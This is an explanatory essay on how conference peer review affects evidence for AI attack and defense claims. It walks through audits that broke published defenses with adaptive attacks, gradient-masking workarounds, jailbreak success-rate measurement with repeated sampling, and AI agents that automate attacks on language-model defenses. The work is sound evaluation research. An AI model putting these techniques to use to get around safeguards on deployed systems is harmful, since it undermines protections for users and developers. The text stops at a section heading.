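# How Conference Peer Review Shapes the Evidence for AI Attack and Defense Claims

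## What attack and defense papers claim, and how conferences judge them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make AI systems misbehave and how designers can stop them. Researchers in the field publish mainly at conferences. In most sciences, researchers present work at conferences and publish it later in journals. Computer science conferences run peer review and publish full papers themselves, and often nobody formally reviews the work again. Attack and defense papers appear at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and at computer security conferences such as IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. These conferences have fixed deadlines, allow authors a short reply to reviewers, and reject most submissions.

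Whether those conditions damage the evidence depends partly on what the papers claim. Claiming to have broken a system is logically different from claiming to have protected one.

### Attacks, defenses and the rules between them

An attack is a procedure that searches for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. For example, an attack on an image classifier that reads road signs might start from a photograph of a stop sign and adjust the pixels until the classifier outputs "speed limit". Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. A defense is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make attacks fail, such as retraining the classifier on altered photographs. With a chatbot, the input is text, and the misbehavior may be a reply that the developer trained the model not to give.

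The words "attack" and "defense" mean little without a threat model, the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. An attacker with no limits could replace the stop sign with a different picture, or tamper with the model's internals. For the road signs, a threat model might state that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model (the "white-box" setting), and may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a defense claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. The threat model also limits what counts as a successful attack. If a defense's designers claim robustness only to changes up to a certain size, a larger change may teach something useful, but it does not break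 the defense.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit describes real attackers poorly, but they defend it as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, but that passing is little evidence of how it would handle those.

### Why a test can only overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, where $D$ measures the distance between two images,

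$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big].$$

The term in bold equals 1 when the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over every permitted version of the image, including the unaltered one, so the image scores 0 if the model mislabels any of them.

Nobody can find this minimum by testing every permitted picture. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values. If the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 256, each value has 17 options, and there are about 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted pictures. Random sampling is little better. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-billion failure, and an adversary does not pick inputs at random.

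So researchers run an attack $A$, which examines some of the permitted versions of each image and returns the most damaging one it finds, $A(x_i)$. They then report

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

Since $A(x_i)$ is itself one of the permitted versions, the minimum over all of them cannot be higher than the score at $A(x_i)$. This holds image by image and therefore for the average:

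$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\le \mathrm{RA}_A(f).$$

Accuracy measured under an attack that doesn't search exhaustively is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The two are equal only if the attack found an error wherever one exists, and readers can't tell from the reported number whether it did. Running several attacks, and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail, can tighten the bound. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change works, or a threat model small enough to check every permitted change.

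A defense's reported robust accuracy can be far higher than its true robust accuracy. In an invented example, a defended classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Its designers run a weak attack that makes it mislabel 200 of the 900, and they report a robust accuracy of 70%. Another group then runs a stronger attack under the same threat model and makes it mislabel 500 more, leaving 200 correct, or 20%. The model did not change between the tests, so its robust accuracy was at most 20% all along, and it could be as low as zero.

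The error of at least 50 percentage points comes from the attack, and this kind of error can only make the 70% figure too high. More test images would not have corrected it, because they reduce only the error from the random choice of images, which is about three points either way with 1,000 images and less than one point with 10,000.

An attack is often weak because it was designed for a different defense. Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, which is computed from the model and indicates which pixel changes would increase its error. Some defenses flatten or scramble the gradient without removing the images that fool the model. Researchers call this fault gradient masking. The model looks robust because the attack can no longer use the gradient to find those images. An attacker who knows about the defense can get around it, for example by querying the model and using its outputs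 to guide the search.

An adaptive attack is one designed for the defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one "of very limited utility". They do not accept the newest published attack at its default settings as a substitute, because its inventors tuned those settings on earlier defenses. A static test set is even weaker than such an attack, because it is a fixed collection of known attack inputs that researchers reuse regardless of the defense.

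The standard is demanding because people who have spent months building a defense must then do their best to break it. Readers have trouble telling whether they really tried, since a failed attack looks much the same in a paper whether the defense was strong or the attack was weak.

### What each kind of paper has to prove

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". To claim that a defense works is to claim that no permitted attack succeeds, but the evidence is always a list of attacks that failed. Weak testing can therefore make a defense look more robust than it is.

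An attack claim can rest on a single case. If an altered stop sign fools a classifier, the claim is proved for that sign and that classifier, and anyone with the model can check it. Poor work by the attacker understates the classifier's vulnerability rather than exaggerating it.

That holds only for the cases shown, though, and attack papers usually claim more: that the method works on models in general, or that it beats earlier methods. These claims depend on which models the researchers targeted, which older attacks they used as baselines, and how they scored success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a scoring rule counts as successful, and the choice of rule matters even in the simple case of image classification. In the invented example, the weak attack succeeded on 200 of the 900 images that the model had right, or 22%. A scorer who also counts the 100 images that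 the model had wrong from the start gets 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly before the altered one can count. For a chatbot, someone must also decide whether a reply was harmful.

A familiar weakness of baselines is that whoever proposes a new attack also tunes the old attacks it is compared with, and benefits if they perform badly. Defense papers have the same conflict of interest, because whoever designs the defense also chooses and tunes the attacks used to test it.

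Evidence for a claim can vary in both breadth and reliability. Breadth is the range of attacks, defenses, models, datasets and budgets on which researchers tested the claim. Reliability is how well others can reproduce a result and how well it measures what the paper says it measures. Testing a defense on six datasets with the same misdirected attack gives broad evidence of little value, while one careful adaptive test on a single dataset may be quite reliable despite being narrow. A result can also be reproducible without being reliable, since rerunning the weak attack in the example would give 70% again even though that isn't the model's robust accuracy.

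### One conference cycle, from deadline to decision

NeurIPS, for example, holds one round of review a year. For 2026, abstracts were due on 4 May and full papers on 6 May. The main text could be up to nine pages long. Authors could add supplementary material, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook does not require reviewers to read it, so they may miss an account of how carefully somebody tuned an attack if it appears only there.

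Authors were due to get their reviews on 22 July, eleven weeks after the deadline, but NeurIPS (2026) had to take the reviews offline because of a technical fault and re-release them on 23 July. The eleven weeks also had to include matching papers to reviewers. Each reviewer rates a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. An overall score of 4, "borderline accept", is for a technically solid paper whose merits outweigh faults such as limited evaluation. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and can choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

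The rebuttal is the authors' reply to the reviews, made within a fixed period before the decision. At NeurIPS in 2026, this period ran from 27 July to 3 August and included discussion between authors and reviewers. Authors could report new results but could not submit a revised paper, and NeurIPS told reviewers to base their recommendations on the original submission. The formal limit was 10,000 characters per review, but in its July newsletter NeurIPS (2026) allowed authors to exceed it by posting several comments.

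Area chairs are the researchers who oversee a paper's reviewers and recommend a decision. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which they also began telling authors, before the rebuttal, which concerns would decide the outcome. From 3 to 10 August the reviewers and area chairs deliberated without the authors. Decisions came out on 24 September, twenty weeks after the paper deadline, for a conference opening in Sydney on 6 December.

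The NeurIPS review schedule leaves little room for extra steps. In 2025 some authors asked why they could not answer objections that area chairs had raised independently. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), doing this fairly would have taken extra weeks and disrupted conference planning. That year the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. ICLR (2026) reports a similar rate of 27.4%, but this counts every valid submission, including the many that authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, or 39%.

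### How security conferences differ

Security conferences typically take papers more than once a year. ACM CCS had deadlines on 14 January and 29 April for its 2026 meeting, and USENIX set deadlines of 25 August 2026 and 26 January 2027 for the next USENIX Security. An author who needs two more months for a hard experiment can therefore submit to a later deadline without waiting a year. However, if either conference rejects a paper after review in the first cycle, the paper cannot be resubmitted in the second cycle for the same meeting.

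Security venues have also used major revisions, a decision that NeurIPS lacks. A promising paper goes back for substantial new work, and the same reviewers then reassess it. NDSS still offers this option for its 2027 symposium. The reviewers list the required tasks, which may include new experiments, and the authors have three weeks in the summer cycle or four in the fall cycle to complete them. Each paper can get only one major revision. This is about the best remedy available for a defense paper with a weak evaluation, because a reviewer can make acceptance depend on testing the defense against an adaptive attack.

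Major revisions have become rarer at security conferences. USENIX dropped them for its 2026 symposium and left at most two weeks of "shepherding", in which a committee member checks that the authors have made agreed changes. ACM CCS allows minor revisions, which ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* limits to small additions such as minor experiments. For 2027, IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* permits only acceptance or rejection, based on the submitted paper and anything reviewers explicitly request during the rebuttal. The conference publishes a short statement of the committee's remaining concerns with each accepted paper. AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* keeps major revisions for a small number of first-round papers. Security conferences' reputation for allowing more revision than NeurIPS is now only partly accurate.

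USENIX expects every paper on the security of machine learning to state a threat model that covers the attackers, the parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. Many security venues also run artifact evaluation, in which a committee checks a paper's code and data. This evaluation is usually voluntary and happens after acceptance, as at IEEE S&P, so it cannot affect whether the paper is accepted.

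In all of these procedures, reviewers judge a paper after its results exist. Preregistration doesn't change this, but it shows readers what the researchers planned. Before the experiment, the researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis. With a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and accept the paper in principle before anyone knows the results.

### The argument that review is to blame

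The case against conference review has four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others.

1. Acceptance favors strong positive results.
2. Reviewers often miss weak evaluations in the time they have.
3. Rebuttals favor quick additions over hard tests.
4. Therefore the published evidence is narrower and more optimistic than the claims it supports.

The conferences' own rules partly support the idea that positive results do better and partly contradict it. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, and it tells reviewers that new insight from evaluating existing methods counts as original work. But it also sets a high bar for negative results and requires them to be surprising. If the designers in the invented example had run the stronger attack themselves, they would have had a defense with 20% robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed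 defenses soon turn out to have had incorrect or incomplete evaluations, so this result would surprise nobody. If another group breaks the defense after publication, that group has a successful attack to report, which is a positive result. The field can therefore reward researchers for exposing failures in other people's work, but not in their own. Straight replication fares worse at USENIX, which excludes replication submissions from its 2027 symposium.

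Reviewers miss weak attacks because the task is hard as well as because time is short. To see that an attack was weak, a reviewer has to think of a better one, for a defense that may be only months old. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. These figures measure workload but not how many bad evaluations passed review.

NeurIPS's rebuttal rules could work for or against a paper that lacks an adaptive attack. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing power for significant experiments at short notice, and asks area chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for more experiments. Producing an extra table from an existing script in eight days is far easier than developing a new adaptive attack. But the same handbook also has area chairs tell authors when a valid objection is too large to resolve in a rebuttal, and a missing adaptive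 attack could be such an objection. Data on how scores change after rebuttals are needed to show which effect is stronger.

Peer review can make published defense claims too optimistic even if no one is dishonest. Imagine two defenses, each with a true robust accuracy of 20%. One team tests weakly and reports 70%, while the other tests well and reports 20%. If reviewers favor the higher number and cannot see why it is higher, they accept the paper with the worse test. These errors do not cancel out over many papers, because an incomplete search for attacks can only overstate robustness.

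The part of the conclusion about narrow evidence is less well supported. Rebuttals are said to favor quick additions, and these are often another dataset or model, which makes the evidence broader. The additions may not make it more reliable if the authors run the same weak attack on each. Rebuttals could therefore broaden the evidence and leave it just as optimistic, which is not quite what the fourth premise implies.

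Carlini and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a different cause, the difficulty of security evaluation. They also warn that people who have worked hard on a defense easily persuade themselves that it works. Both problems would remain without conference deadlines. Retesting published defenses with stronger attacks can show how much the original papers overstated their results, but the overstatement could come from peer review or from these other causes. Attributing it to peer review also requires evidence about what reviewers accept, what they overlook and what they get authors to change.

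## What happened when published defenses were tested again

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly built new attacks for published defenses and used them to retest the defenses' robustness. Most of the evidence comes from three of these audits, all on image classifiers. Almost every defense failed in all three, even though hardly any of the designers in the first audit had tried an adaptive attack and nearly all of those in the third had.

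### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 several groups had turned from classifying altered images correctly to detecting them, so that the system could reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose this approach. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color images in ten categories, such as trucks and airplanes).

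Carlini and Wagner began with a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors. Even against this attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed. For example, one that monitors the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of the images from two simple older attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Part of that drop may come from the re-test, because Carlini and Wagner had to train their own copy of the detector and found the training very sensitive to its settings.

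Next they designed an attack for each detector, and every detector failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One method trains the classifier to put altered digits in an eleventh class, after the ten for 0 to 9. It caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker didn't account for it. When the attacker did, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger.

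Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference but traced it to a quirk of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so pixels at the edge are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks push them slightly above zero. The difference was not detectable on CIFAR-10.

The auditors' own attacks did not always work at first. One defense runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack the auditors designed for it. They found that the way they had combined the attack's two goals made the gradient search work poorly, so they switched to a different approach. A designer who stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported an adaptive attack and still reached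 the wrong conclusion.

### How gradient masking makes a defense look strong

By 2018 most designers tested their defenses with attacks that follow the gradient over many steps. Such an attack starts from the original image and repeats one operation:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big).$$

$L$ measures how wrong the classifier is about an image whose true label is $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient. The attack moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the threat model allows.

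Suppose a defense rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees it. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96. Tiny changes don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and $x_{k+1}=x_k$ at every step. After a thousand steps the attack returns the original picture, and the designers record a robust accuracy equal to the ordinary accuracy.

Images that fool the classifier still exist when the defense rounds pixel values. If the threat model allows changes of up to 8, the attacker can raise a pixel from 100 to 105. Because 100 rounds to 96 and 105 rounds to 112, the classifier's input changes by 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find such changes by running the image through the defense as usual but calculating the gradient as if the rounding were absent. This gradient is inexact, but it usually points in a useful direction because the rounded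 image is close to the original.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe two other ways a defense can mask its gradient. A defense may change the image or the model at random, so a gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over several draws solves this, and ten draws were enough for one defense they tested. Or a defense may process the image in a long loop, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow enormously as it passes back through.

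They also list warning signs that an attack is searching badly. An attacker who can see inside the model (white-box) can do everything that one without that access (black-box) can, so if a black-box attack does more damage, the white-box attack must be searching badly. Many small steps should also beat a single large one, and an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, since it could replace the picture entirely.

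### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses in papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses that offered proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, under each paper's original threat model.

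Original and re-tested figures are available side by side for five of the nine papers:

| Defense | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the auditors' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes each color value as a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (for example, rebuilding the image from clean patches) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
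| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image toward more typical ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

ImageNet is a much harder collection of photographs, and the papers allowed attackers different amounts of change, so the rows are not a ranking.

Among the other four papers, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network fell to 0% accuracy. Its designers had tested it against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. A detection method fell to 5%, although its designers told the auditors that it was not intended as a defense. Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with a similar one drawn by a generative model, was the one defense only partially broken, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST.

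The fourth was adversarial training, in which designers train the classifier on new attack images they generate during training. It scored 47% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its designers' claims. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored only 30% under the same limit on changes, so adding the new defense made the older one worse. Thermometer encoding's designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

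Some of the evidence against these defenses was already in the original papers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack, and a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one is one of the warning signs. The random resizing paper considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradient would vanish. The auditors broke the latter two defenses with roughly the kinds of attack that the papers had dismissed.

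### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried, 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this had made the results trustworthy, they chose thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each illustrating a distinct idea. If two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defense they had selected, whatever the outcome.

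All thirteen defenses fell substantially below their claimed accuracy, most of them to the level of a model with no added defense. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or altered images to the designers of every defense. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The original evaluations were often described as adaptive but weren't. Designers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. One of the thirteen defenses deliberately masked gradients, two years after the ICLR audit had shown how to get around gradient masking.

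The 2018 audit needed new techniques, but the 2020 auditors used only well-known tools. Their attacks were also simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried. They therefore called the problem "methodological rather than technical". No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and the auditors concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense.

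### What standardized testing fixed

Designers who choose and tune their own attacks can go wrong without noticing, and a standard test removes those choices. In the same year as the thirteen-defense audit, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Writing the attacks as $A_1,\dots,A_4$, the reported score satisfies

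$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A_j(x_i))=y_i\big]\ \le\ \min_j \mathrm{RA}_{A_j}(f).$$

The second inequality reflects the gain from combining attacks. If two attacks each leave 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified, but only 300 stay correctly classified under both, the combined score is 30% instead of 50%. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the original evaluations did on average, so the improvement didn't depend on using more.

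*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on the test, which let readers compare defenses under one threat model and one set of attacks. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

As the first inequality shows, AutoAttack's score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can't replace adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is better than a static test set because it computes new images for every model, but it doesn't change its approach when a defense has an unusual component. Because the test is fixed, a designer who tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may have kept the one that AutoAttack is least effective against. RobustBench allows for this by listing each model's best known accuracy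 next to its AutoAttack accuracy, so anyone who finds a stronger attack can correct the record. The RobustBench team credits its NeurIPS reviewers with making the paper's discussion of standardized and adaptive attacks more balanced.

The defenses that survive retesting have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. It adds that defenses with proofs typically cover only changes too small for a person to see and need a lot of computation. Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes this comparison, which RobustBench omits, and finds that the gap has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

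### Re-testing by AI agents

Re-testing might become routine if agents could design adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close agents were to doing this. Each agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the permitted limit so that the defense fails. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses, from the 46 papers whose code the team could get running, and 24 versions that two researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

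The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted a defense as broken when its accuracy fell below half its normal level. By that measure, the best single agent broke 21% of the real implementations. Much of the difficulty came from the code. No agent in the preprint broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of a popular software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

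An agent's failure to break the other 63% of defenses is therefore no sign that they are robust. A successful attack isn't conclusive either, because the team sometimes simplified a defense or used settings that may not have been the best. They warn against judging the original defense by a break in the benchmark. Still, an attempt on one defense in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74, which a conference could afford for every defense paper it receives. The scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

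*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms against language models that outperformed all of more than thirty existing methods, and that tuning alone substantially improved the existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated re-test of ten defenses for language-model agents, which found that fixed tests often overstate protection and that many of the defenses either were insecure or made the agent much less useful. These results weaken the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but they do not refute it, because an automated search can still miss attacks that a person would find.

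### Why language models may be harder to test

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the largest human-led audit in this area, gave results much like the earlier ones. It re-tested twelve recent language-model defenses and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

Better evaluations might not be enough to fix this. In their ICML 2026 paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that the field has moved from simpler problems, which it had not solved, to ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

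They argue that attacks on chatbots are harder to define because they lack the clear goal and clear limit that attacks on image classifiers have. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Under some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the model. Work on training data has a similar problem. For example, researchers who want to know whether a model has "forgotten" one document can't easily separate it from the many near-copies and summaries elsewhere in the data.

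These problems are harder to solve partly because text comes in discrete units. An attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel slightly, so following the gradient works less well. Rando and colleagues say that skilled people still find worse failures than automated searches do. Without a formal goal or a limited set of attacks, designers have little hope of proving that a defense works.

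Defenses for language models are hard to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. They must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model can avoid harmful replies by refusing every request. Companies change their hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to test the same system as the first.

Rando and colleagues set out four opposing views, including the following three. One is that the field is harder because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, which would itself be a kind of progress. Another is that chatbot safety is in one respect simpler than image classification, because a model should never give out certain information, whereas a classifier must still label a picture of a cat "cat". They reply that people can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, so even an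 absolute ban is hard to specify and test. A third view is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough, but they worry that such systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test rigorously.

The fourth view, that newer models are harder to attack, is the most direct challenge to the paper's title. Rando and colleagues concede that it may be true of average attempts but maintain that the worst case has barely improved, which is a much narrower claim than "not making any progress". An average-case improvement is useful to a company that wants to reduce everyday misuse, but it is irrelevant to a paper's claim that no permitted attack succeeds.

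Their argument is also stronger for some of the six research areas they examine than for others. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, has every difficulty on their list. Tests of whether a particular document was in the training data have fewer. They acknowledge that success is often easy to measure for attacks that hijack an agent through text it reads, for instance by checking whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. AutoDojo's automated re-test concerns attacks of this type.

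If they are right, however, peer review is less to blame, because even a committee with unlimited time could not properly check a claim if nobody had defined what would count as breaking it. They propose that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers of the second kind stick to narrow, well-defined problems.

### How far the audits reach

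The three image audits broke 30 of 32 methods. The 32 were not a random sample, so the failure rate among all published defenses may be different.

The audits cover a small part of the literature. The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. The same team's search for defense papers found 1,652 candidates. Their filter deliberately let in some irrelevant papers, but even if half of the candidates were irrelevant, the known failures would be about 4% of the rest. Counting papers understates an audit's reach, though, because some broken ideas must have close variants in other papers, just as dozens of defenses are variants of adversarial training that differ in ways that don't matter to an attacker.

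Only the 2018 audit gives something close to a failure rate, because it covered every paper from one conference that met a stated rule. The rate was seven of nine, or 78%. Counting the three excluded papers makes it seven of twelve, or 58%. These figures have no sampling error for ICLR 2018 itself, but they are very rough estimates for other years and venues. If the nine were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure would run from about 40% to 97%. The thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit can't narrow that range, because the auditors chose them for variety.

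Auditors have reasons to pick defenses they expect to break. The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint notes that academics rarely consider breaking one defense a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. A researcher who tests ten defenses and breaks two has less to publish, so audits that broke few defenses may have gone unpublished. The published audits have partial safeguards against these biases. The 2017 audit covered the first papers to appear, the 2018 audit reported the two defenses that held, and the 2020 auditors fixed their list before they knew the results.

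The auditors are also a small group. Nicholas Carlini helped write all three image audits, the 2025 language-model audit, AutoAdvExBench and the position paper, and Florian Tramèr helped write all of these except the first two image audits. This overlap is a less serious weakness than it would be in a field that relied on judgment, because a successful attack on an image classifier is easy to check and the auditors published their code. It matters more for the choice of targets and for the broader account of a field that keeps repeating its mistakes, which others might give differently.

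A break shows that a defense's reported number was wrong, but not that the idea behind the defense is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they broke may improve robustness in another form. Some broken defenses also had real effects, though much smaller than their designers had claimed. Defense-GAN still classified 55% of altered digits correctly, and one of the 2017 detectors forced attackers to make changes to MNIST digits almost twice as large, enough for people to start to notice them.

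The biggest gap in the case against peer review is the lack of data on rejected papers. The 2018 and 2020 audits sampled only papers that conferences had accepted. If 78% of accepted defenses fail and 95% of rejected ones would have failed, reviewers are filtering out bad evaluations, but not nearly enough of them. If only half of the rejected ones would have failed, reviewers are making the literature worse. The audits are consistent with both possibilities. The 2017 sample offers limited evidence about research before selection, because Carlini and Wagner chose papers by date rather than venue. All ten methods failed, so weak testing was probably normal among researchers before any committee chose which papers to accept.

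The auditors also had the benefit of hindsight. Reviewers for ICLR 2018 could have spotted some warning signs, but they could not have asked for attack techniques that Athalye and colleagues had not yet published. By 2020 reviewers no longer had that excuse. The techniques were in print and the code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request, but the papers had still been accepted.

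## How far reported attack success can be trusted

Papers that introduce new attacks on chatbots often report success rates near 100%. Researchers make several choices that affect this rate, and nearly all of them can raise it. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a chatbot comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

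Researchers start with a list of harmful requests and choose a target model. The attack alters each request, the model replies one or more times, and a judge labels each reply a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Finally, a rule combines the labels for each request. With $n$ requests, up to $K$ replies to each, and $J(q_i,y_{it})=1$ when the judge counts reply $t$ to request $i$ as a success, the usual rule is

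$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le t\le K} J(q_i,y_{it}).$$

Because each request is scored by its most successful try, a request that fails 99 times and succeeds once counts as a full success. The "attempts" in an attack success rate are therefore usually whole requests, regardless of how many tries each one took.

Requests that the model would have complied with anyway can raise the reported success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. In that comparison, 31% to 52% of them counted as successes without any attack, depending on the model. Only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Short lists also add chance error. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

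The target model and the attack's settings can matter even more. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack in 36 settings against three small open models. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests for one model and 17% for another. On the first of these models, the average over all settings was 16%, so a paper that reported the best setting would overstate typical performance fivefold. But an attacker could try every setting, and each of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one, so 81% would understate the risk for someone defending the model. That 100% figure is not fully reliable either, because the judge could make a mistake on any of the 36 attempts at each request.

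More attempts raise the attack success rate even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=1\%$, this chance rises from 1% for one attempt to 98% for 392 attempts.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one paper picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request when testing its own attack, but took a single reply when testing an older attack. It reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the older one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show which attack is stronger.

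A fairer baseline is to send the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to one model 50 times and measured a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the published comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The five-point gap is only a rough guide, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and the 83% is partly due to harmless requests on the list. Still, most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, which suggests that many of them added little beyond repeating the request.

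### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

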